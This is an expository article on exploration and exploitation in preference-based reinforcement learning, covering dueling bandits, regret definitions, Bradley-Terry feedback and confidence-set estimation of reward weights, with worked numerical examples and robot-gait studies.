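# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences

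## Background: learning from comparisons of whole trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write down a formula for the reward, but for many tasks nobody can do that well, and a badly chosen formula lets the agent score highly while doing something its designers never wanted. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent shows a person two pieces of its behaviour, the person says which is better, and the agent learns how to behave from a series of these answers instead of from a formula.

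The agent chooses which behaviours the person sees, so it faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If it keeps trying poor behaviours, someone has to put up with them, but if it settles early on one that looks good, it may never find the best. Learning from comparisons changes this old problem in ways that are easy to miss.

### A walking robot and its judge

In *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots*, Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2020) tuned the walking gait of AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot on a treadmill. In each round the robot tried two gaits, one after the other, and a human operator said which was better. The operator cared first about whether the robot could walk at all, then about whether it stayed upright when the treadmill changed speed or something disturbed it, and last about harsh noises and how the gait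 looked. The experimenters limited each round to two gaits because operators had trouble remembering the details of more.

The *state* of the robot is the position and speed of its joints at a given instant. An *action* is what the controller does in that state, such as setting the torque of each motor. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. An *episode* is one attempt at walking, from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in it. (For a language model, a trajectory is one full response.) The theory assumes that every trajectory has a *return*, a total reward that represents how satisfied the operator is with it and that the learner never observes.

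The same policy can produce different trajectories, such as a steady walk on one attempt and a stumble on the next. The operator judges trajectories, but the learner is looking for the best policy, so a good policy can lose a comparison through bad luck even when the operator makes no mistake.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, set out the protocol that most of the theory assumes. One round, or *duel*, goes like this:

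1. The learner chooses two policies.
2. It runs each of them for one episode, which gives two trajectories.
3. The judge says which trajectory is better. That answer is a single bit.
4. The learner updates its estimate of the reward, and of how the environment responds to actions if it does not know that already.

AMBER-3M is a simplified case because its learner did not have to learn what to do in each state. It chose only five numbers, such as forward speed, step length and foot clearance, and an optimisation program turned them into a gait.

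Comparisons spare people from having to give numerical scores. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) sought to make walking in a motorised exoskeleton comfortable for the wearer. They argue that people find it hard to put reliable numbers on such an experience but can say whether they liked this walk more than the last one. Judges could compare single actions instead of whole trajectories, but Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) point out in their review of the field, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, that to rank two actions by their long-term merit the judge must know where each one leads. With complete trajectories, the judge can look at the outcome.

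### From hidden returns to one bit

To learn anything from the answers, the learner needs some assumption about how they relate to the returns. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of trajectories A and B, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Equal returns give 50%. A difference of 0.2 gives 55%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%.

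At 55%, a judge who follows this model picks the worse of the two trajectories 45 times in 100. A learner that relied only on repeated comparisons of two such trajectories would need about 400 of them to distinguish the preference from chance by two standard errors, whereas the AMBER-3M experiments lasted 30 and 50 rounds.

The formula depends only on the difference in returns. Adding ten to every return leaves each probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show how good a gait is in absolute terms.

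Bradley-Terry is an assumption about the judge, and other curves are possible. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the logistic version, but their theoretical analysis assumes that the probability rises linearly with the difference in returns. With a slope of one quarter, the line also gives 55% at a difference of 0.2, but it reaches certainty at a difference of 2, where the logistic curve still leaves a 12% chance of the wrong answer. The exoskeleton study used a third curve, based on the normal distribution. All three models assume that judges err most when the trajectories have similar returns, and that only the difference in returns affects the answer. An operator whose taste drifts during the session would violate the second assumption.

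### Features and linear rewards

The AMBER-3M learner searched a grid of 7,840 combinations of gait settings, and its first experiment tried 27 of them. No learner can estimate that many gaits separately from so few trials, so the learner must use answers about one gait to learn about others.

The standard way to arrange this is with *features*, which are numbers that describe a trajectory. A reward is *linear* when the return is a weighted sum of the features:

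R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + w_dφ_d(τ).

Here τ is the trajectory, the φs are its d features and the ws are their weights. The learner can compute the features but does not know the weights, so to learn the reward it only has to estimate the d weights.

Suppose that the operator values each metre walked at 0.1 and each stumble at −0.5. Gait A covers 8 metres with one stumble, for a return of 0.3. Gait B covers 6 metres with one stumble, for a return of 0.1. The difference is 0.2, so the operator prefers A with probability 55%. The *feature difference*, the features of one trajectory minus those of the other, is 2 metres and 0 stumbles. Either answer therefore gives the learner a little information about the value of distance and none about the penalty for a stumble. To learn about stumbles, it must show the operator two trajectories with different numbers of stumbles, and one of those will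 probably be a bad walk.

Novoseller and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, and let each feature count how often the trajectory visits one particular pair of state and action. The weight on that feature is the reward for taking that action in that state, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. With 20 states and 4 actions, there would be 80 weights to learn. Pacchiano and colleagues allow features of the whole trajectory that do not break up into steps, such as whether the robot's gait stayed symmetrical from beginning to end. With these more general features, the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, and the number of possible policies is vastly larger.

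The linearity assumption allows features of any complexity. Its main restriction is that someone has to supply them in advance.

### Exploration with and without scores

The simplest setting for the trade-off is the *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. In each round, the learner picks one of K options, or *arms*, each with an unknown average payoff, and sees the resulting payoff. The learner exploits by picking the arm with the best record so far and explores by picking another arm, which may be better than its record suggests.

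Suppose one arm has paid out on 6 of 10 tries and another has failed on its only try. A learner that always picks the arm with the best record will never try the second arm again, although a single failure is weak evidence. Thompson sampling, also called *posterior sampling*, avoids this problem. The learner randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each arm, given its record, and picks the arm with the higher draw. If it started by treating all rates as equally likely, it would pick the second arm about 19% of the time here, and less often if that arm kept failing.

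Learning from trajectory comparisons departs from this picture in two ways. The first is that feedback is relative. In an ordinary bandit, exploitation still produces data, because each pull of the favourite arm sharpens the estimate of what it pays. In a duel, full exploitation means running the favourite against itself, and the answer is a coin toss. As Novoseller and colleagues observe, the learner pays for both trajectories but gets information about rewards only from the difference between them. So a learner that stops paying for exploration has more or less stopped learning too. (Not entirely, when the environment is random: two runs of one policy can come out differently, and the judge's choice between them then carries some information.)

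The second change is that one answer covers a whole trajectory. The control program of AMBER-3M ran about a thousand times a second, so ten seconds of walking involve about 10,000 control steps. The operator's single bit compares two gaits, so it covers about 20,000 steps and does not show which of them mattered. Working that out is the *credit assignment* problem. It directly affects exploration, because when two trajectories are very different, the operator may give a confident answer that the learner cannot attribute to any particular difference.

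### From dueling bandits to trajectories

Relative feedback was first studied without trajectories. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues used search engines as their motivating example. A company installs a search system with K ranking methods and wants to find the one its users like best. Users do not give scores, but the system can mix the results of two methods in one list and infer from their clicks which method they prefer. The proposed algorithm explores first and then exploits. It compares a candidate method with each of the others in turn, discards any that are clearly worse, and replaces the candidate if another is clearly better. When only one method remains, the algorithm uses it for both sides of every later comparison.

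*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) merged the two phases. Its algorithm, Self-Sparring, uses Thompson sampling to draw two arms from the learner's current beliefs, then compares them in a duel. While the learner is uncertain, the two draws usually differ and the duel is informative. As it grows confident, both draws are more often the same arm, so exploration declines without an explicit decision to stop. The paper also models similarity between arms, so a duel between two arms updates beliefs about others like them. The exoskeleton and AMBER-3M learners both derive from this algorithm.

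Meanwhile, other researchers were already comparing trajectories with a different aim, to ask the human as little as possible. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had a robot show an expert one new demonstration at a time, which the expert ranked against the best so far. They chose each demonstration by how useful its ranking was likely to be, and found that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two standard test problems. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed the expert pairs of short clips that began in the same state, and chose pairs on which plausible policies disagreed. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the approach to neural networks with the same aim.

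Dueling Posterior Sampling combined these two lines of work. Novoseller and colleagues took the double draw from Self-Sparring, applied it to policies instead of arms, and proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. *Regret* is roughly the return lost by not running the best policy from the start. In their problem statement, they write that over-exploration "of bad trajectories will incur large regret", while under-exploration can keep the learner from ever reaching the best policy.

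### Costly runs and costly labels

How much the first of those failures matters depends on how much harm a bad trajectory does, and the two lines of work differ on this. Wilson and colleagues assume that the learner has a good simulator, so it can easily run as many policies as it likes, most of which no human will ever see. The scarce resource is the expert's attention. The same is true of the neural-network methods. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that human feedback can amount to as little as 1% of the agent's actions, with clips only one or two seconds long. A terrible policy harms nobody in a simulator, but the learner can still waste a question to the expert.

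Novoseller and colleagues assume instead that a run takes as much time and effort as an answer. This assumption fits physical robots well. In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (2021), the robots AMBER and Cassie walked for about a minute with each setting, and the experimenters tested 50 settings in one hour with AMBER and 100 in two hours with Cassie. That is 72 seconds per setting, most of it spent walking. With an exoskeleton, a bad gait wastes time and may also be uncomfortable or unsafe for the person wearing it.

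A method designed for one situation can do badly in the other. Yue and colleagues point out that older algorithms for finding the best item from noisy comparisons give every comparison the same penalty, and so make many comparisons between items far from the top. That may be efficient if only the number of comparisons matters, but it works poorly if the penalty is larger for comparing worse items.

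In an extreme case, Tucker and colleagues' second experiment fitted the AMBER-3M robot with springy feet and deliberately left the springs out of the model that generated the gaits. With many of the early gaits, the robot could not walk at all. Under their protocol, a round in which neither gait works can end with no preference recorded, so the learner uses two runs without getting even the one bit of information that a preference provides.

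## Deciding what to count as regret, and what each failure costs

Regret measures the losses from bad trials and from settling too early on a single scale. But a duel involves two policies, the judge gives votes instead of returns, and someone may want to keep the final policy. Researchers have defined regret differently to handle these details, and a method that does well under one definition can do badly under another.

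### The loss in one duel

Let s(π) be the expected return of policy π, averaged over the trajectories it might produce, and let π* be the policy with the highest expected return. If the learner runs πₜ and πₜ′ in round t, Pacchiano and colleagues define the regret after T rounds as

R(T) = Σ [ s(π*) − (s(πₜ) + s(πₜ′)) / 2 ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

The formula uses expected returns, so the regret a policy adds does not depend on whether a particular run happens to go well or badly.

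Suppose three policies, A, B and C, have returns of 1, 0.8 and 0, and each produces the same trajectory every time. In a duel between A and B, the learner loses nothing on A and 0.2 on B, so the average regret for the round is 0.1. The average is 0.5 for A against C and 0.6 for B against C.

Both policies count toward regret because the learner runs both. The wearer of an exoskeleton, for example, has to walk with each gait before comparing them. In *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015), the learner receives the average reward of its two options in each round but sees only which one won. If the formula counted only one policy, the learner could make that one its favourite and use the other to try anything without adding to its regret.

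Novoseller and colleagues add the two losses instead of averaging them, so the same behaviour has twice the regret. Their T also counts environment steps. A duel between two h-step episodes uses 2h steps, so 1,000 duels of 20-step episodes correspond to T = 40,000. These choices don't change how fast regret grows, but they can mislead anyone comparing the constants in two bounds.

### Counting only the better policy, or only the worse

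Sometimes the worse option in a duel should add no regret. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives the example of a food-delivery app that recommends restaurants. If the customer's favourite is on the list, a bad restaurant beside it does no harm. But in a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods, every result from the worse method takes up space that the better one could have used. The table shows the regret from each duel between A, B and C under the three ways of counting.

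| Duel | Average of the two | Better policy only | Worse policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A against C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B against B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Since no policy has a negative loss, the average of the two losses is at least half of the larger one and at most all of it, so the average and worse-policy counts of regret grow at the same rate. Under the better-policy count, however, a learner that always keeps A as one of the two policies can explore with the other forever without adding regret.

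Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, keeps the option with the most wins minus losses and compares it with challengers. They proved that the expected number of rounds without the best option stays below a constant, however long the run. If a round counts as regret unless the best option is in both places, their bound for a variant of the algorithm includes a term that grows with log T. The constant in the first bound can be large. For A, B and C, where the closest pair splits the judge's votes 55 to 45, it is a little over 5,000 rounds, which is about half of a run of 10,000 but only about 0.5% of a run of a million.

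Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) argue in their survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, that the three definitions do not lead to fundamentally different problems if the learner knows the number of rounds in advance, because most methods first identify the best option from as few comparisons as possible. That is a fair description of methods that then put the winner in both places. But those methods leave the free place unused, and Chen and Frazier's improvement comes from using it.

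Papers define "weak regret" and "strong regret" inconsistently. "Weak regret" usually counts only the better of the two options, as in the survey, *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) and *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026). But *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026), which studies comparisons of whole trajectories, uses "pairwise (weak) regret" for the average of the two policies. "Strong regret" means the average in the 2018 paper and the worse option in the survey, while Chen and Frazier use it for the number of rounds in which the best option did not fill both places. If one paper reports constant weak regret and another reports growing weak regret, the second method isn't necessarily worse, because the papers may be using different formulas. From here on, "regret" means the average.

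### One problem, or an average over many

A regret bound must also specify which problems it covers. Novoseller and colleagues bound *Bayesian* regret. They assume that the environment and rewards are drawn from a known prior distribution, and they average the regret over those draws. Pacchiano and colleagues treat the reward weights as fixed but unknown and prove a *worst-case* bound, which holds for every set of weights up to a given size.

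Bayesian regret and worst-case regret can differ a great deal. Suppose a learner has a regret of 100 on 99% of the problems drawn from its prior and 5,000 on the remaining 1%. Its Bayesian regret is 149 and its worst-case regret is 5,000. The Bayesian figure is a good guide for a company that will train thousands of robots on problems like those in the prior. An engineer with one robot and one operator faces only one problem, and if the prior was badly wrong, the average over it does not describe that problem. But a worst-case bound may depend mostly on problems that nobody will ever meet.

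Bounds also differ in how they account for randomness. An expected-regret bound averages over the judge's errors and the learner's own random choices. A high-probability bound, such as that of Pacchiano and colleagues, holds in all but a small share δ of runs. If δ is 5%, the theorem places no limit on regret in up to one run in twenty.

### The policy left at the end

Many users do not mind if the learner loses return during training, as long as its final policy is good. For them, the relevant quantity is *final-policy error*, the expected return of the best policy minus that of the learner's final policy.

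Pavlovic and colleagues take a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds as a sign that the value of the learned policy converges to the optimum. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that cumulative regret gives no guarantee about the last policy. This objection holds if "the learned policy" means the last one. For example, a learner could run C against itself in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and A against itself in all the others. After 10,000 rounds its regret would be only 100, but its last policy would be C, because 10,000 is a perfect square.

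The user can fix this by picking at random from the policies run so far. The expected error of the chosen policy is the regret divided by the number of rounds, which here is 0.01. So low regret does lead to a good policy, provided the user doesn't just take the most recent one.

A learner can incur enormous regret and still end with an excellent policy, because final-policy error doesn't count the bad trajectories generated during learning. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore offer two variants of their algorithm. One draws reward weights around its current estimate, which favours policies that already look good, while the other draws them around zero, regardless of which policies look good.

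### Counting lost votes instead of lost return

The returns in these definitions are hidden, and some researchers prefer a measure based on the judge's preferences. *Preference regret* replaces each policy's lost return with the probability that the judge prefers the best policy to it, minus one half. This quantity is averaged over the two policies in each round and summed over rounds.

Preference regret is the usual choice for dueling bandits, partly because it makes sense even when there are no returns. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four options. The first beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the other three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. No set of returns could produce that cycle under the Bradley-Terry model, but the first option is still the best in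 the sense that it beats every other, so preference regret can be measured against it.

When returns do exist, the two measures are closely related. With the linear link that Gajane and colleagues discuss, return regret is exactly twice preference regret. For the logistic curve, Pacchiano and colleagues first note that the same policy is best on both measures, because the logistic function always rises. They then show that

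return regret / (2(e + 1)) ≤ preference regret ≤ return regret / 2.

Since 2(e + 1) is about 7.4, preference regret is between 13% and 50% of return regret, so if either grows more slowly than T, the other does too.

The claim assumes that the feature vector of a trajectory and the vector of weights each have length at most 1, which keeps all returns between −1 and 1. Two returns can therefore differ by up to 2, but the proof only considers differences between 0 and 1. The claim still holds over the full range, because a direct calculation shows that the left-hand inequality is true for differences up to about 3.5 and fails only beyond that.

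Preference regret understates large failures because the logistic curve flattens. Compared with the best policy, a policy whose return is 5 lower loses 0.493 in preference probability, and one whose return is 10 lower loses 0.49995. The second policy loses twice as much return but gets almost the same penalty, because no policy can lose more than 0.5 in preference probability. Running it once adds about as much preference regret as ten runs of a policy whose return is 0.2 lower, although those ten runs lose a total return of only 2. If a return of −10 represents a fall that breaks the robot's leg, preference regret counts that fall about the same as ten slightly clumsy walks.

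If the differences in return are bounded, the two measures still grow at the same rate, but the ratio between them rises with the size of the differences. Return regret is about four times preference regret when the differences are small, and it can be twenty times as large when they reach 10. Preference regret is therefore good enough for judging whether a learner eventually finds the best policy, but it is a poor measure of how much return the learner lost before then.

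There is a second complication when trajectories vary. Pacchiano and colleagues define the preference between two policies by putting their expected returns into the logistic function. This is not the share of duels that a policy wins. Suppose that policy P always returns 0, while policy Q returns −1 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. Q has the higher expected return, 0.1, and by their definition the judge prefers it with probability 52.5%. But in actual duels, Q wins only 34% of the time. A learner that simply counted votes would choose the wrong policy, and more votes would only make it surer. (The features help here, since they let the learner see that Q's rare wins came from exceptional trajectories.)

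### Too much exploration and too little, in numbers

Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. It is *sublinear* if the regret per round, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero as T grows. If R(T) is √T, for example, the regret per round is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

Both failures, taken to the extreme, produce linear regret. A learner that keeps choosing at random among the three duels between different policies loses 0.1, 0.5 or 0.6 each round. The average is 0.4, for a total of 4,000 after 10,000 rounds. A learner that settles on B loses 0.2 a round, or 2,000 in total. The first learner has higher regret because it never uses its evidence to choose duels, but that evidence is ample to show that A is best, so it could return A at any time, whereas the second learner would return B.

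Real learners fall between these extremes, and a smaller version of the problem shows the trade-off more clearly. Suppose the learner has already discarded C. It runs A against B for m rounds, each adding 0.1 to the regret. It then picks the policy that won the majority of those duels and runs it against itself for the rest of the T = 10,000 rounds. These later rounds add no regret if the winner is A and 0.2 each if it is B.

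The judge prefers A 55% of the time. After m duels the number of votes for A has an average of 0.55m and a standard deviation of about √m/2, so a tie would lie √m/10 standard deviations below the average. With the normal approximation,

expected regret ≈ 0.1m + 0.2(T − m) · Φ(−√m/10),

where Φ(−z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than z standard deviations below its average.

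| Duels of A against B (m) | Chance of settling on B | Cost of the duels | Expected cost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 16% | 10 | 314 | 324 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 40 | 44 | 84 |
| 600 | 0.7% | 60 | 13 | 73 |
| 900 | 0.13% | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| 2,500 | under 0.0001% | 250 | 0 | 250 |

On the left side of the curve, where m is small, the learner explores too little. The first 100 duels incur a loss of 10 and reduce the expected later loss by almost 700. Further duels help less and less. Going from 400 to 600 duels adds a loss of 20 and removes about 30, while going from 600 to 900 adds 30 and removes about 11. The curve is lowest near m = 560. On the right side, the learner already knows the answer for practical purposes, so the curve becomes a straight line that rises by 0.1 with each duel.

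The two values of m also carry different risks, which the expected loss doesn't show. With m = 2,500, practically every run loses 250. With m = 100, about five runs in six lose only 10 and the sixth loses 1,990, so no single run loses the expected 324. An engineer who tried this learner three or four times could easily see only the small losses and conclude that 100 duels are enough.

Using final-policy error would lead to a different choice, because it falls with every additional duel. By that measure, 2,500 duels are better than 600, although they incur more than three times as much regret.

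The best m also depends on T. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) describes a practical problem with methods that need T in advance. If the planned run is too long, the method explores more than it needs to. If it is too short, the run ends before the method has found the best option, and the method has to start again with a longer run.

### The free duel gives no information

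In the first table, A against A is the only duel with zero regret, so a learner must choose it in nearly every round to keep regret low. But when A always produces the same trajectory, the answer is a coin toss, and the learner, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues put it, effectively abstains from gathering further information. Gajane and colleagues call this need to give up information when confident a "structural bias toward exploitation" that ordinary bandits do not have.

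This is the central difficulty of the subject. In an ordinary bandit, an option that won through luck will usually do worse later, and the learner may then go back to the alternatives. In the example above, a learner that settles on B because of a lucky majority keeps comparing B with itself. The results are random, so it never gets any evidence that it made a mistake. To find out, it would have to try another option, which adds regret if B was the right choice.

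When trajectories vary, a duel between a policy and itself gives the learner some incidental information, but the learner cannot control what that information is about. If a gait never includes long steps, comparing it with itself will never show whether the operator likes them, though long steps may be what would make another gait better. Pacchiano and colleagues keep one record of the feature differences that occurred, to estimate the reward, and another of the expected differences between the two policies, to choose the next pair. A duel between identical policies adds nothing to the second record, so their method never selects one for its incidental information.

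The regret needed to gain a given amount of information therefore varies between duels. Komiyama and colleagues measure the information in a comparison by how far its win probability is from 50%. In their example with the circle, they recommend eliminating the second option by comparing it with the fourth, which beats it 90% of the time, instead of with the best option, which beats it 60% of the time. The duel between the two inferior options adds twice as much preference regret but provides about eighteen times as much information. Running poor policies is over-exploration only when duels with less regret would have settled the same question, or when the question no longer matters.

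Low regret is possible in dueling bandits even though the learner does not see its own reward. Gajane and colleagues place dueling bandits in a wider family of problems where the reward is hidden in this way. Regret grows linearly with T in the problems classed as hopeless, as T to the power 2/3 in the hard ones, and as √T in the easy ones. The paper's upper and lower bounds, which match except for a logarithmic factor, put dueling bandits among the easy problems.

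The learner needs the most duels to separate policies with similar returns, but each of those duels adds little regret, and so does each round spent on the worse policy. If two policies differ in return by a small amount g, a duel between them adds g/2 to the regret. The learner needs about 16/g² duels to tell them apart by two standard errors, which adds 8/g in total. Settling on the worse policy adds at most gT over T rounds. With g = 0.2, telling the policies apart adds 40. With g = 0.02, it would add 400 and take 40,000 duels, but in a run of 10,000 rounds the learner loses at most 200 by settling on the worse policy. The worst case is where the two totals are equal, at g = √(8/T), and the regret there is √(8T), or about 283 for 10,000 rounds.

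### What a sublinear bound rules out

In the example with A and B, every duel between the two adds 0.1 to the learner's regret. A learner with sublinear regret can't spend a fixed share of its rounds on such duels forever, because even a 1% share would make its regret at least 0.001T. It also can't settle on B, because its regret would then grow by 0.2 a round. Regret would be linear in both cases.

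The algorithm also cannot stop exploring at a fixed point unless it is certain to have found the best policy by then. Komiyama and colleagues prove that a dueling bandit algorithm that does well on every problem with a clear winner must, over a long run of T duels, compare each inferior option with better ones at least about ln T / d times, where d is their measure of information per comparison. For B against A, d is about 0.005, so the minimum is roughly 200 ln T duels. The number of informative duels must therefore keep growing while their share of the total keeps shrinking.

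Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain why this many duels are also enough. If the learner explores until the chance of a wrong choice is at most 1/T, the T rounds that follow add only a constant to its expected regret. In the example, m = 200 ln T achieves this. At T = 10,000, that means 1,842 duels and a regret of about 184, which is cautious given that the minimum is 73. At a million rounds, it means 2,763 duels and a regret of about 276, while a learner that kept to 600 duels would have a regret of about 1,490.

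Long-run guarantees can take millions of duels to become informative. The main theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues, for an environment whose workings the learner already knows, gives a regret bound that can be computed explicitly. With two features, vectors no longer than 1 and a 5% chance that the bound fails, it is roughly 200,000 at T = 10,000. Under the same assumptions, returns lie between −1 and 1, so even a learner that always ran the worst policy would lose at most 2 per duel, or 20,000 in total. The bound falls below this trivial limit of 2 per duel only after about three million duels, and until then it rules out neither failure.

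Even a tight bound on regret would not identify the cause of a loss. In the example with A and B, a learner has an expected regret of about 92 whether m = 360 or m = 900. With m = 360, it loses 36 on its duels and, on average, 56 by settling on the wrong policy. With m = 900, it loses 90 on its duels and, on average, 2 afterwards. The learner with m = 360 should explore more and the one with m = 900 should explore less, but the total regret is too similar to tell them apart. They could be distinguished by a record of which policies ran against each other and when.

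## Estimating the reward and its uncertainty from comparisons

The learner's only evidence about the reward is its record of duels. Each entry holds the feature difference x between two trajectories and the judge's answer. The learner must estimate the reward weights w from these entries. It also needs a measure of how far off the estimate could be, to decide whether another duel is worth its regret.

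### Fitting the weights

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Let y be 1 if the judge preferred the first trajectory and 0 if not, and let σ be the logistic function. The learner looks for the w that maximises

Σ [ y log σ(w·x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·x)) ],

where w·x is the difference in returns that the weights predict. This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. Suppose that in 100 duels the first gait covers 2 metres more than the second, with the same number of stumbles, and wins 55 times. The likelihood is highest when σ(2w) = 0.55, which gives a weight of 0.1 per metre.

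If the first gait had won all 100 duels, there would be no best weight, because a larger one would always make that result more probable. Pacchiano and colleagues penalise larger weights more heavily. If the estimate still exceeds a limit known in advance, they replace it with the weights within the limit whose predictions are closest to its own. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues search only within the limit. Their problem is convex, so standard optimisers can solve it efficiently.

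With a linear link, the estimate has a closed form. Novoseller and colleagues code each answer as +½ or −½ and rescale the rewards so that the average answer is exactly w·x. They then use *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a small pull towards zero:

ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ y x, where V = λI + Σ x xᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the pull toward zero. In the example, Σ y x is 10 and V is 401 when λ = 1, so the estimate is about 0.025, which is the earlier 0.1 per metre multiplied by the slope of one quarter.

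The two methods give similar estimates when returns are close, but they diverge as the gap grows. If one gait wins 99.3% of its comparisons with another, the logistic model estimates a return difference of 5, while a line with a slope of one quarter gives only 2. If the judge follows the logistic curve, ridge regression will underestimate the largest differences.

### The design matrix and the confidence set

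V is the *design matrix*. It starts at λI and adds one term for each duel, built only from the feature difference. The judge's answers do not enter it. With V the learner can define a *confidence set*, which contains every w such that

(w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ) ≤ ρ².

With two features, this set is an ellipse centred on the estimate, and with more features it is an ellipsoid. The number ρ is the *confidence radius*. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where V is large and wide where V is small.

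In the example, every feature difference was 2 metres and 0 stumbles. With λ = 1, the ellipse after 100 duels extends about ρ/20 either side of the estimate for distance and ρ for stumbles. After 10,000 such duels, it extends about ρ/200 for distance and still ρ for stumbles. The extra 9,900 duels make the ellipse about ten times narrower for distance but slightly wider for stumbles, because ρ has to grow slowly with the number of duels for the guarantee to hold throughout.

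For any pair of policies with expected feature difference x, the error in the predicted difference in returns is at most

ρ √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x).

This is the quantity that matters for exploration. It can be large even for two policies that the learner has run many times, if it has never compared them with the right alternatives. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a simple case with three options, one worth 1 and two worth 0. Comparing the two worthless options shows only that they are about equal. A learner that keeps sampling them because they are uncertain will not learn how they compare with the good option.

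An ordinary bandit with linear rewards does not have this problem, because running an option updates V with that option's own features. Novoseller and colleagues found that the standard regret proofs for those bandits do not carry over to learning from comparisons, because the proofs assume that whatever adds regret also contributes fully to learning.

Some unknown directions are harmless. In Novoseller and colleagues' model, every trajectory has the same number of steps, so the visit counts in a feature difference always sum to zero, and duels give no information about a constant added to every reward. Taken literally, their proposition that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones can't hold in this direction, where V never grows. But the constant adds the same amount to every return, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

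The constant does matter if episodes vary in length. In the Mountain Car problem, a standard test in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, each step has a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal. Adding 2 to every reward would make it best to stay in the valley. But the variation in length also lets the learner detect the constant, by comparing longer trajectories with shorter ones.

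### Kappa, or how little a near-certain answer teaches

The design matrix gives a duel the same weight whether its outcome was uncertain or nearly certain, so it overstates how much information nearly certain duels provide. If the difference in returns rises from 0 to 0.5, the better trajectory's chance of winning goes from 50% to 62%. If the difference rises from 5 to 5.5, the chance goes only from 99.3% to 99.6%, and a learner would need a great many votes to detect the change.

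The slope of the logistic function at a difference z is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. Its inverse is

1 / σ′(z) = 2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ.

*Kappa*, written κ, is the largest value of this inverse over all the differences in return that the problem allows.

| Largest difference in returns | Chance that the better trajectory wins | κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 2.3 |
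| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 148 |

The κ column also gives the approximate number of duels needed to estimate that difference with a standard error of 1. κ grows exponentially with the difference, and returns are sums over steps, so κ can be much larger for long episodes. If two trajectories can differ by 0.5 per step, κ can reach about 22,000 for 20 steps and 485 million for 40. The title of *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) refers to this growth, where R_max is the largest possible reward and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

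These figures describe the least informative duels, which a learner can often avoid. Suppose two good gaits have returns of 10 and 9.8, and a fall has a return of 0. The gaits beat the fall 99.995% and 99.994% of the time, so duels against the fall will hardly ever show which gait is better. If the gaits are compared with each other, the votes split 55 to 45, and about 400 duels are enough to tell which is better. A bound with a large κ covers the case where the learner has to rely on duels like those against the fall.

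Some bounds contain κ and others √κ, depending on whether the analysis accounts for the lower noise of near-certain answers. With n duels between the same two trajectories, the share of votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope, which is also p(1 − p), converts this into an error in the return of 1/√(n p(1 − p)), or √κ/√n at worst. Near-certain answers give little information about the return, but their lower noise partly makes up for this. A cruder analysis uses the largest possible standard error, ½/√n, and dividing that by the slope gives κ/(2√n). At a difference of 5, the two results are 12/√n and 75/√n.

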